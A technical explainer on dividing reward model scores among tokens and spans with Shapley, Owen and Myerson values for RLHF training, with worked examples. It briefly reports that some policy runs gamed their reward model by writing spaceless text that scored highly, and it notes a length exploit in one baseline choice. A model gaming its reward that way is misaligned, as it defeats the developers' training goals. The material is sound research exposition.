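# Shapley value attributions of reward model scores to tokens and spans

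## Why one score for a whole response has to be divided

Shapley value attribution of reward model scores is a technique for training language models. Chatbot developers commonly use a second model, the reward model, to grade each whole response with a single number. The technique divides that number among the response's words or phrases, using a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing what a group has earned together. This is meant to let training act on the particular words that raised or lowered the grade.

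A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2), then draws one and appends it. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end. In reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and receives rewards, the text so far is called the state, the next token is the action, and the language model is the policy, meaning the rule that chooses actions. A response of 200 tokens is a sequence of 200 actions, which receives a single score after the last one.

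### How a reward model learns to score

People struggle to put a number on an answer but can usually say which of two answers they prefer, so reward models start from such choices. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a person chose and one that the person rejected. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the two scores into a probability:

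P(the person prefers the chosen response) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predicted probability depends only on the gap between two scores. If the gap is 0, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if it is 2, the higher-scored response has an 88% chance. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of zero has no natural meaning. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI system for summarizing Reddit posts and set the zero themselves, by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

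The scores can also be wrong. On held-out pairs, the reward models in that reproduction matched the human choice 63% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 69% at 6.9 billion. Errors in a score carry over to the shares, even when the division is exact.

The reward model computes its score from its internal state at the last token, where it can draw on all the text before. The training loss applies only at that position, so the model isn't trained to score earlier tokens. Huang and colleagues still read off a number at every other token. For a summary that began "Been with GF for", the readings started at −4.87 and −4.47, sank as low as −7.04, and reached 0.65 at the end marker. Across all their models, readings before the end marker were almost always negative, and the researchers treat them as invalid. Some reward models do score each step of a piece of reasoning, but Chan, Sun and colleagues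 (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that training them this way needs far more detailed human feedback.

### The reward at each token

In reinforcement learning, the reward model's score becomes the terminal reward, given only at the last token. Another term is usually added to it, because a policy that maximizes the score alone can drift into strange text that the reward model rates highly. This happened in two of the 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues. The two runs achieved a higher training reward than the others, but they produced summaries with no spaces between words, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their output to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time.

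To discourage such drift, developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charge the policy for departing from it. This charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let p_t be the probability that the policy gave to the token at position t, and q_t the probability that the reference model gave to the same token. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, a system that uses Shapley values as rewards, write the standard reward in a form equivalent to this:

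- at every token before the last: R_t = −β · log(p_t / q_t)
- at the last token, T: R_T = −β · log(p_T / q_T) + r, where r is the reward model's score

The constant β scales the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Huang and colleagues used 0.05, so a token that the policy picks with twice the reference probability incurs a penalty of 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. In one response from their logs, the reward model's score of 4.50 is at the end marker, and the other entries are KL penalties. The policy therefore gets a number at every token, but as Chan and colleagues note, the penalties contain no information about how to raise the score. Lambert reports that many developers who train models to reason now switch the penalty off, which leaves a reward of zero everywhere but the end.

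### Turning rewards into updates

A policy gradient algorithm samples responses and then changes the model's parameters so that each sampled token becomes more or less probable, in proportion to some weight. In symbols, the direction of the update is the average over sampled responses of

Σ_t Ψ_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability of token a_t after the text s_t, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and Ψ_t is the weight. Everything about credit sits in Ψ_t. It could be the total reward of the response. It could also be the return-to-go, which is the sum of rewards from token t to the end and leaves out whatever came earlier.

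Leaving out the earlier rewards looks like throwing data away, yet it does not change the average update. Take any quantity b whose value is settled before the model draws the token. Its average effect on the update is

Σ_a π(a | s) · b · ∇ log π(a | s) = b · Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = b · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to one whatever the parameters are. Rewards already received are such a quantity, so including them adds only noise. The argument has a condition, though: the earlier reward must really be settled. A KL penalty on the third token is settled by the time the model draws the tenth. Suppose instead that somebody scores the finished response, divides the score, and books part of it at the third token. That share may depend on the tenth token, and dropping it can then change the average update.

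The same identity lets an algorithm subtract a baseline from the weight, provided that the baseline depends only on the text so far. The natural choice is V(s), the return that the policy can expect on average from that text onward. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after adding token a, then

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

is the advantage of that token. A positive advantage makes the token more probable next time, and a negative one makes it less so. Nobody knows Q and V exactly, and algorithms differ in how they estimate them.

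Language models are usually trained without discounting later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end, each token's return-to-go is then the final score, apart from the KL penalties, so any difference in credit between two tokens has to come from the baseline.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a critic, an additional network trained beside the policy to estimate V at every token. The basic building block is the change in the critic's forecast:

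δ_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Ignoring the KL penalty, if the critic expects a score of 1.5 before a phrase and 0.4 after it, the phrase receives −1.1 before the reward model has scored anything. PPO usually adds the later δ's as well, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per token. At λ = 0.95, the value in Huang and colleagues, the δ at the end of a 50-token response counts toward the first token at about 8% of its full weight, so the credit given to early tokens depends heavily on the critic. PPO also stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the desired direction, by 20% in that setup, and this limit gives the method its name.

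In principle, then, PPO already spreads the signal across tokens. Huang and colleagues start their critic from the reward model and describe the trained critic as "effectively acting as a per-token RM". In practice, the critic has to learn its forecasts from the same terminal rewards, over a vast range of partial texts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this problem, calls such a critic notoriously difficult to train accurately and gives this as a reason for doing without one.

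Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each, and uses the group's average score as the baseline. Four responses with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 average 1, so their advantages are +2, 0, −1 and −1. (The original formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.) Every token in the best response receives the same +2, whether it is part of the answer or only punctuation.

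Zhang considers giving every part of a response the same score workable for shorter responses but increasingly poor as they get longer. A typical early chatbot response was about 500 tokens long. Solutions to hard competition math problems are 10,000 to 30,000 tokens long, and software agents that use tools over many turns can produce several hundred thousand. One wrong tool call at the third turn then receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

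### A good phrase and a bad phrase under one score

Suppose a user asks how to treat a fresh red wine stain on a cotton shirt, and the model replies, "Blot it with cold water, then iron it dry." Blotting is good advice, but ironing is not, because heat can set the stain. If the reward model gives the reply 1.0 and the group's average is 0.4, GRPO assigns +0.6 to every token, and "iron it dry" becomes more probable along with the rest. If the average were 1.6, every token would receive −0.6, and the model would become less likely to recommend cold water.

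Working out which actions produced an outcome is the credit assignment problem. Both updates above are right on average. Over many samples, replies that blot without ironing will score higher than replies that do both, and the accidental encouragement of the hot iron will cancel out. But this takes many samples, and Zhang argues that the noise in the update grows with the number of actions that share one signal, so long outputs suffer most. Dividing the score of 1.0 into, say, +1.8 for the blotting and −0.8 for the ironing would push both phrases in the right direction after a single reply. Training on the undivided score also works, but it is slower and a run is more likely to go wrong.

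Interest in the problem has grown quickly. Zhang counts 56 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 that directly change how credit for an outcome is assigned to a language model's actions.

### Equal shares and attention shares

The simplest method, the uniform baseline, divides the score equally among the tokens. Attention-based credit (ABC), which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides it in proportion to the attention weight that the reward model's last layer gives each token when computing the score. The reward model calculates these weights anyway, so ABC needs almost no extra computation.

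Equal shares contain no information about which words were good. They do change the timing. The return-to-go now falls steadily from the whole score at the first token to a single share at the last, and the critic gets something to learn from at each position. Chan and colleagues tested both divisions in PPO against the ordinary terminal reward, holding the total reward per response constant. GPT-2 wrote positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of a preference-trained reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model answered single questions. They report these average rewards over the course of training:

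| Task | Terminal reward only | Uniform | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On dialogue, the uniform division achieved most of ABC's gain over the terminal reward, but on film reviews it did worse than the terminal reward. Length seems to be part of the explanation. When the experimenters increased the length of the film reviews in steps from 20–30 tokens to 140–160, training on the terminal reward became unstable and more runs collapsed, although the surviving runs did about as well as those on short reviews. Training stayed stable with all the divided rewards, including the uniform one. The experimenters did not search widely for settings that might have stabilized training on the terminal reward, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a more sophisticated division may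 beat the terminal reward partly because it gives feedback earlier, and comparing it with the uniform division helps show how much this matters. Cao and colleagues include both the uniform division and ABC among their baselines.

In the wine stain example, both rules give the mistaken advice "iron it dry" a positive share of the score of 1.0. Attention may even give it the larger share, since a reward model could well attend to a mistake. Attention weights are never negative, so every share has the same sign as the score, a limitation that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. That sign depends on the choice of zero point. To give the ironing advice a negative share, a rule must compare the score with what it would have been without that advice, and the Shapley value is built from such comparisons.

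## Shapley's axioms of 1953, applied to a scored response

We can split the wine stain reply into two pieces, "Blot it with cold water" and "then iron it dry". Suppose the reward model scores the full reply 1.0, the blotting advice alone 1.8, the ironing advice alone −0.8, and an empty reply 0. The ironing advice lowers the score by 0.8 with or without the blotting advice, so its obvious share is −0.8, which leaves 1.8 for the blotting advice.

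Most phrases are harder to assign a value to, because their effect depends on the rest of the response. For example, "Repeat this twice" adds little to the score without the instruction before it. Shapley (1953), in *A Value for n-Person Games*, gave a general rule for such cases.

Shapley's rule is for games in which players can cooperate and share what they earn. In a scored response, the players are the tokens, spans or sentences that receive credit, and a coalition is any subset of them. The coalition value v(S) is the reward model's score when only the players in S are present. The prompt isn't a player. Cao and colleagues, for instance, always give the reward model the full prompt, followed by the response with every word outside S replaced by a blank. The marginal contribution of player i to coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the score when i joins.

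### Three tokens and eight scores

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, train language models on rewards of this kind, and they explain the calculation with the response "I like apples". They made up the scores:

| none | I | like | apples | I like | I apples | like apples | I like apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

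One way to divide the 2.1 is to add the tokens in reading order and give each one the increase it brings. "I" gets 0.3, "like" raises the score to 0.9 and gets 0.6, and "apples" gets the remaining 1.2. But another order gives other shares. If "apples" comes first, "I" raises the score only from 1.2 to 1.3 when it joins next, and gets 0.1. The Shapley value is the average over all the orders:

| Order of joining | I | like | apples |
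|---|---|---|---|
| I, like, apples | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| I, apples, like | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| like, I, apples | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| like, apples, I | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| apples, I, like | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| apples, like, I | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Average | 0.317 | 0.617 | 1.167 |

Every row sums to 2.1, so the averages do too. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

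Many of the orders repeat the same comparison. What a player adds depends on who is already there, and the order in which they arrived makes no difference. Grouping the orders by who came first gives the usual formula for n players:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every coalition S without player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. With three players, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the pair. For "I", this gives

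0.3/3 + (0.9 − 0.5)/6 + (1.3 − 1.2)/6 + (2.1 − 1.7)/3 = 0.317

The paper by Koo and colleagues has two slips in its printed working for this calculation. It has 0.6 − 0.2 in place of 1.3 − 1.2, and 1.0 − 0.7 in place of 2.1 − 1.7. The paper's final shares (0.32, 0.62 and 1.17) still match its table of scores.

### The four axioms

Shapley started from the other end. He wrote down properties that a division ought to have and proved that only one rule has them all. Textbooks and papers now usually list four:

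- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full response minus that of the empty one. Dividing the reward changes where in the response it arrives, and the total stays the same.
- Symmetry: if two players make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get equal shares. A token earns nothing extra for being rare, or for coming last.
- Null player: a player that never changes the score, whichever coalition it joins, gets zero. A comma that the reward model ignores in every context should receive no reward.
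- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two scores, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two. Merrick and Taly, in *The Explanation Game* (2019), state the axiom for weighted sums. If a developer's reward is 0.7 times a helpfulness score plus 0.3 times a safety score, then each token's share is 0.7 times its helpfulness share plus 0.3 times its safety share.

The original list had three axioms. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, efficiency applies to any coalition T that carries the whole game, meaning that players outside T never affect any coalition's value. The members of T must then share exactly v(T). This also covers the null player, because adding a player who contributes nothing to T leaves the total at v(T), so that player receives zero.

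### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The proof breaks a game into unanimity games, each of which can be divided in only one way under the axioms. In a unanimity game, a coalition is worth a fixed amount c if it contains every member of some group T, and nothing otherwise. Players outside T never change the value, so they get zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which by efficiency are c divided by the size of T.

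Every game in which the empty coalition is worth zero is a sum of unanimity games, and one can find them by working up from the smallest coalitions. In the example, the single tokens are worth 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2. "I like" scores 0.9, while its two tokens separately add up to 0.8, so the pair has a bonus of 0.1. "I apples" scores 1.3, while its tokens add up to 1.5, so its bonus is −0.2. "Like apples" has no bonus. These pieces add up to 1.9, but the reward model gives the full response 2.1, so the remaining 0.2 is a bonus for having all three tokens.

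By additivity, each token's value is the sum of its shares of the unanimity games. "I" gets its own 0.3, half of 0.1, half of −0.2 and a third of 0.2, which comes to 0.317. The same calculation gives 0.617 for "like" and 1.167 for "apples". A rule that satisfied the four axioms could give different values only by dividing one of these games differently, which the axioms rule out. Averaging over orders satisfies all four axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

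Each axiom is needed. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, take efficiency for granted and note that any two of the other three axioms still leave room for a different rule. Applied to "I like apples", four rules that each break one axiom give these shares:

| Rule | Axiom it breaks | I | like | apples | Sum |
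|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | none | 0.317 | 0.617 | 1.167 | 2.1 |
| Leave-one-out | efficiency | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Reading order only | symmetry | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Equal shares | null player | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Proportional Shapley value | additivity | 0.328 | 0.613 | 1.160 | 2.1 |

Chan and colleagues tested equal shares as their uniform baseline. The proportional Shapley value splits each group's bonus in proportion to what its members score on their own, so "apples" gets most of the bonus of any group it belongs to. In this example, the result hardly differs from the ordinary Shapley value.

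Leave-one-out removes one player from the full response and records how far the score drops. It takes the least compute of any way to measure what a phrase contributes, since it needs only one reward call per player plus one for the full response. The shares add up to 2.4 because leave-one-out gives a group's whole bonus to every member. Removing any one of the three tokens loses the 0.2 they earn together, so each token gets the full 0.2, whereas the Shapley value gives each a third of it.

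### Redundancy and complementarity

Shapley values and leave-one-out can differ much more than this. Suppose a response contains two sentences, either of which would earn the full score of 1.0 without the other. Whichever sentence joins first adds 1.0 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Leave-one-out gives both of them zero, because removing either one leaves the score unchanged. A model trained on the leave-one-out shares would learn nothing from this response, even though it earned the full score.

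Now suppose that each sentence scores 0 by itself and the two together score 1.0, as a premise and a conclusion might. The Shapley value is again 0.5 each. Leave-one-out gives each sentence 1.0, for a total of twice the reward. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) has a three-player version, where the output is the product of three inputs, all equal to 1. Every input has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the inputs are added in a fixed order, the last gets 1 and the others get 0. The paper uses this fixed-order attribution as a counterexample to a claim that symmetry follows from some of the other axioms.

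The Shapley values are the same in both two-sentence cases, although deleting one sentence would leave the score unchanged in the first case and eliminate it in the second. So a share of 0.5 does not predict how the score would change if the model left that sentence out next time.

Repetition can also shift credit between players. Kumar and colleagues derive the effect of adding an exact duplicate of an existing player, and their formulas apply to any two players that can fully replace each other. Suppose two pieces of advice, A and B, score 1.0 each alone but 1.4 together because they overlap. Each gets 0.7. If the response repeats B and the repetition never changes the score, the total is still 1.4, but A's share drops to 0.6 and the two copies of B get 0.4 each. The repetition moves 0.1 of credit from A to B, and the second copy gets a positive share although it added nothing to the score.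 Counting both copies as one player would restore the 0.7 each, so the shares depend on how the response is divided into players, which the axioms don't specify.

### When the empty response doesn't score zero

In Shapley's theory, the empty coalition is worth zero by definition. A reward model may not score an empty response at zero, because its zero point is arbitrary, and an empty answer will usually score well below a decent one. The shares therefore add up to v(all) − v(empty). *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye and colleagues, 2019) uses this form of the efficiency axiom, as does *RankSHAP* (2024), which applies Shapley values to models that rank search results. Koo and colleagues keep the score of the empty response as a separate term next to the shares.

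The Shapley value uses only differences between coalition values, so the score's arbitrary zero point does not affect it. Attention-based shares, by contrast, all take the sign of the score. Lowering all eight scores for "I like apples" by 1.5 gives the empty response a score of −1.5 and the full response a score of 0.6, but leaves the Shapley shares at 0.317, 0.617 and 1.167. They add up to 2.1, the difference between the full and empty scores.

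Cao and colleagues define v(empty) as zero instead of using the reward model's score for the empty response, which changes the result. With the lowered scores, the shares become −0.183, 0.117 and 0.667. They now add up to the reward model's score of 0.6, but "I" has gone from a small reward to a small penalty. The axioms explain the change. Setting v(empty) to zero amounts to adding a second game, in which every coalition with at least one member is worth the empty response's score of −1.5. The three players are interchangeable in that game, so each gets a third of −1.5, or −0.5, on top of its proper share. In general, every share is off by the empty response's score divided by the number of players.

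If v(empty) is measured, the shares add up to the response's score minus v(empty), rather than the score that the developer wanted to maximize. This is harmless as long as v(empty) depends only on the prompt, because it then acts as a baseline. But if the "empty" response is a row of blanks as long as the original, its score may vary with length. The policy can then influence the gap between the training reward and the reward model's score, and it could learn to write at whatever length makes the blanks score badly.

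### Symmetry when words come in order

Symmetry applies only to coalition values, so two sentences that a reader finds equally good can get different shares if the reward model scores them differently. A similar point arose in a dispute over explaining predictions. Sundararajan and Najmi had described a function that adds two inputs, both equal to 2, where the inputs get different Shapley values because one is further above its average. They considered this a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), reply that the axiom holds for the game of including or omitting inputs, and that it makes sense for the more unusual value to get more credit. Symmetry therefore doesn't correct for a reward model's quirks. If the model gives unduly high scores to responses containing the word "certainly", the shares will reflect that.

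A more serious objection to averaging over orders that never occur is that a language model writes from left to right, so each token can influence all the later ones. Frye and colleagues argue that the axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models, and they propose relaxing symmetry when something is known about causes. Their asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If every earlier token counts as a cause of every later one, only the reading order remains, and the score of "I like apples" divides into 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2.

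The asymmetric version handles repetition well. The first statement of a point gets full credit and the second copy gets zero, which is probably what a developer wants. It handles complementary sentences badly, because the conclusion would get the whole 1.0 and the premise it depends on would get nothing. Kumar and colleagues also object that the results are sensitive to how much the analyst claims to know about causes. No axiom determines which version to use, but the symmetric one seems the safer default for a reward signal, because giving no credit to the set-up of a good argument is a worse failure than crediting a repeated point twice.

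### Additivity and its critics

Game theorists have objected to additivity since the 1950s. People who play two games at once can bargain across them, so the fair division of the combined game may not be the sum of two separate divisions. This objection has little force for text because it depends on bargaining. Additivity is useful when a reward is a weighted sum. A developer who combines a helpfulness model with a simple length penalty can divide the helpfulness score among tokens by Shapley's rule, work out each token's share of the penalty by hand, and add the results.

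The additivity axiom doesn't apply when scores are combined in some way other than a sum, such as taking the lowest of several reward models' scores, or when a score is capped. If a developer caps rewards at 1.5, "like apples" and the full response both score 1.5, and the Shapley values become 0.183 for "I", 0.383 for "like" and 0.933 for "apples". "I" loses 42% of its value and "apples" only 20%, because "I" adds nothing when it comes after the other two, which already reach the cap. One therefore has to apply the cap to each coalition's score before computing the Shapley values. Scaling down the uncapped values to sum to 1.5 would give a different result.

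Someone who still distrusts additivity can reach the same rule without it. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaces both additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity. Suppose that a developer retrains the reward model, and a phrase now adds at least as much as before to every coalition. Strong monotonicity requires that its share does not fall. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this together with efficiency and symmetry. (His proof is for games where separate coalitions never lose by merging, which redundant sentences violate, but the same kind of argument works without that restriction.)

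The proportional Shapley value fails Young's test. If "apples" is worth 1.0 more in every coalition, "I" still contributes exactly what it did before, yet its share rises from 0.328 to 0.334. There is no obvious reason for a training signal to behave this way, so Young's version is the better defense of the Shapley value for this purpose.

Kumar and colleagues raise a broader objection that neither set of axioms resolves. The axioms determine one division for a given game, but somebody has to choose the game first, and different choices lead to different shares. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are a poor way to explain models to people except in narrow settings. Their argument rests partly on what people expect from an explanation, which matters less in training, where nobody has to read the shares and the test is whether the policy improves.

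The dependence on the chosen game matters just as much in training. Shapley acknowledged it in his introduction to *A value for n-person games* (reprinted online by Cambridge University Press, 2009), where he lists three assumptions from earlier game theory: that players can transfer what they earn, that they cooperate, and that the coalition values represent the game adequately. The first two cause no trouble here, because a reward is a number that can be divided at will and words have no interests of their own. The third requires the reward model to give sensible scores to fragments like "I apples", although it was trained on complete responses.

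## Grouping words into spans: the coalition values of 1977

A response of N tokens has 2^N coalitions. Exact Shapley values therefore take more than a million reward calls for a 20-token response, and would take about nine quadrillion for the 53-token summaries that Cao and colleagues train on. Most of those calls would score text that rarely occurs in real writing. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), a paper on explaining text classifiers, gives the example of a film review that reads "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." Computing the contribution of "not" requires scores for many fragments such as "It not heartwarming".

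Both problems shrink if neighboring words join and leave coalitions together. Making each phrase a single player is the simplest way to do this, but then the words inside a phrase get no shares of their own. Two rules from 1977 keep the words as players and restrict which coalitions count. Guillermo Owen's rule is for players who have already formed groups, and Roger Myerson's is for players who can cooperate only through their neighbors.

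### Owen's value for players in groups

The Shapley value averages what a token adds over all orders in which the tokens can join. The Owen value uses only the orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. If "I" is one group and "like apples" is another, this excludes two of the six orders for "I like apples", those in which "I" joins between the other two tokens. In the other four, "I" adds 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, so its Owen value is 0.35. Averaging over the same four orders gives 0.60 for "like" and 1.15 for "apples". The Shapley values for "I", "like" and "apples" are 0.317, 0.617 and 1.167.

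For a token i in a group B of b tokens, where the response has m groups, the formula is

Ow_i = Σ_R Σ_S [ |R|! · (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] · [ |S|! · (b − |S| − 1)! / b! ] · [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ]

Here R is any set of groups other than B, Q is all the tokens in those groups, and S is any subset of B that excludes i. Both weights are Shapley weights, one for groups and one for tokens within a group. The Owen value uses only coalitions that split at most one group, so for sixteen tokens in four groups of four, it needs scores for 464 of the 65,536 coalitions.

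The Owen values of a group's members add up to what the group would earn as a single player. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) notes this in its review of earlier results. If "like apples" is one player, it adds 1.7 when it joins first and 1.8 when it joins after "I", so it earns the average, 1.75. The Owen values of its two tokens, 0.60 and 1.15, also add up to 1.75, but their Shapley values add up to 1.783. So a developer who sums token-level Shapley values over phrases gets different phrase credits from one who treats the phrases as players from the start, while Owen values always give the same credits either way.

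This consistency weakens the symmetry axiom. He et al. list the five axioms from which Owen derived his value. Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom carry over from Shapley, but symmetry now holds only between tokens in the same group and between whole groups. Two interchangeable tokens in different groups can therefore get very different shares. Suppose a ten-token response scores 1.0 if all its tokens are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives each token 0.1. If one token forms its own group and the other nine form another, the Owen value gives 0.5 to the lone token and about 0.056 to each of the rest. That split may be reasonable if the lone token is "not" and the other nine are the claim it negates, but it's hard to defend if the lone token is a period that the parser left over.

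### When the Owen and Shapley values agree

Koo and colleagues work through "I like apples" with the Shapley formula and then explain that in practice they use Owen values, which "provably produce the same solution". Their own example is a counterexample, as the shares above show. For the claim they cite López and Saboya (2009), in *On the relationship between Shapley and Owen values*, who proved something weaker: the Shapley value is the average of the Owen values over all groupings of the same shape. "I like apples" can be split into a pair and a single token in three ways:

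| Groups | I | like | apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| {I} {like apples} | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| {I like} {apples} | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| {I apples} {like} | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.317 | 0.617 | 1.167 |

A training run uses one grouping per response, so it gets one of the first three rows and never the average.

The two values differ because their rules divide the bonuses from the uniqueness proof differently. Shapley's rule divides each bonus equally among the tokens that produce it together. Owen's rule divides it equally among the groups that contain those tokens, then equally among those tokens within each group. When two tokens produce a bonus, both rules give each token half, whether or not they are in the same group. The rules therefore differ in this example only on the three-way bonus of 0.2. Shapley's rule splits it into equal thirds, while Owen's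 rule gives 0.1 to "I" and 0.05 to each of the other two tokens.

The two values therefore agree if every bonus involves the same number of tokens from each group it touches. This always holds when each token is its own group, when the whole response is one group, or when tokens interact only in pairs. If the reward model had scored "I like apples" at 1.9, the three-way bonus would vanish and all four rows of the table would be the same. But reward models process each word in the context of all the others, and there is no reason to expect only pairwise interactions. The gap between the two values is at most 0.033 in the example. On a real response, it depends on how much of the score comes from combinations of three or more words and on how uneven the groups are.

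### Groups inside groups

Words form phrases, phrases form clauses, and clauses form sentences. In 1989 Eyal Winter extended Owen's value to nested groups like these. Owen's setting is the special case with one level of grouping, as *On egalitarian values for cooperative games with level structures* (2024) explains. Winter's value uses only the orders in which the members of every group, at every level, arrive together. It divides each bonus equally among the largest groups involved, then among their subgroups, and so on down to single tokens.

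Cao and colleagues compute such nested values with SHAP, an open-source Python package for explaining model outputs. Its partition method arranges the tokens in a binary tree, where the root is the whole response, each group splits into two smaller ones, and the leaves are single tokens. It then works from the root downward. For "I like apples", with the root split into "I" and "like apples", it goes like this:

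1. Score the empty and the full response, which gives 0 and 2.1.
2. Score each half of the root alone, which gives 0.3 for "I" and 1.7 for "like apples". "I" adds 0.3 when it joins first and 0.4 when it joins last, so it gets 0.35. "Like apples" gets the average of 1.7 and 1.8, which is 1.75.
3. Split "like apples" with "I" absent. The tokens score 0.5 and 1.2 alone and 1.7 together, so "like" adds 0.5 and "apples" 1.2.
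4. Split it again with "I" present. "Like" adds 0.6 if it comes before "apples" and 0.8 if it comes after, an average of 0.7. "Apples" adds 1.0 or 1.2, an average of 1.1.
5. Average the results of steps 3 and 4, which gives 0.60 for "like" and 1.15 for "apples".

The method has to split "like apples" twice, once with the other half of the root present and once with it absent. One level further down, two neighboring groups can each be present or absent, which makes four combinations, and the number doubles again at every level.

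In a balanced tree, with even splits, the number of groups doubles at every level too. Level d below the root has 2^d groups, and the method examines each one in 2^d contexts. Each context takes two reward calls, so the level takes 2 · 4^d. Adding up the levels gives (2N² + 4)/3 calls in total when N is a power of two. Eight tokens need 44 calls instead of 256, and 64 tokens need 2,732 instead of 18 quintillion. Cao and colleagues describe the cost as quadratic in the number of text units, and Koo and colleagues give it as the square of the number of tokens, which is the correct growth rate for a balanced tree.

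The number of calls can also grow faster than quadratically. If the tree splits off one token at a time, separating the first token from the rest, then the second from those after it, and so on, it has N − 1 levels. The number of contexts doubles at each level, and the total is exactly 2^N calls. The tree for "I like apples" has this shape, which is why the steps above used all eight scores. Even with every score computed, the shares would not be Shapley values. A bonus for having every token is halved at each split, so the tokens in a four-token response would get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of it.

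English phrases tend to branch to the right, as in "the cat that chased the mouse that ate the cheese", so a grammatical parse used directly as the partition tree could be deep and lopsided, and therefore require more computation. Most parses would fall somewhere between completely balanced and completely lopsided. Keeping the computation quadratic requires a roughly balanced tree, even where that means splitting grammatical phrases.

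### Myerson's value for words in a line

Myerson's rule uses a network instead of groups. Players can coordinate only if there is a communication channel between them, as Skibski puts it in a doctoral thesis on computing such values. A disconnected coalition is worth the sum of what its connected pieces earn separately. Each player then receives their Shapley value in this modified game.

Text can be treated as a line, a network in which each word is connected only to the words next to it. In "I like apples", the only disconnected coalition is "I apples". Myerson's rule gives it the sum of the scores for "I" and "apples", 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5, instead of the reward model's score of 1.3. The shares become 0.35 for "I", 0.55 for "like" and 1.20 for "apples". They still add up to 2.1 because the full response is connected.

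The reward model now has to score only unbroken runs of words. A response of N tokens has N(N + 1)/2 of them, so a 200-token response has 20,100, fewer than a balanced partition tree would need. No run skips a word, so the model never scores "It not heartwarming". Chen and colleagues' C-Shapley reduces the number further by using only runs within k words of the word in question, which takes a number of calls proportional to k² times the length of the text. They argue that adding "not" to "heartwarming" is about as informative as adding it to "It heartwarming". *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) also scores only runs of neighboring segments, which is closer to Myerson's restriction than to Owen's, despite the title.

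C-Shapley's published formula gives the wrong weight to runs that touch the beginning or end of a text. A run's weight should be the probability that exactly this run has formed around a word when the word joins. For a run in the middle of a text, the words on both sides must still be missing. A run at the beginning or end has only one such neighbor, and the full text has none, but the formula assumes two everywhere. *GStarX* (2022), a paper on explaining models that process networks, points out the error and gives corrected weights. For "I like apples", where every run except "like" touches an end, the original weights would distribute less than half of the 2.1. In a long text, the error affects only words near the ends. However, if the longer runs are left out, the shares also need not add up to the score.

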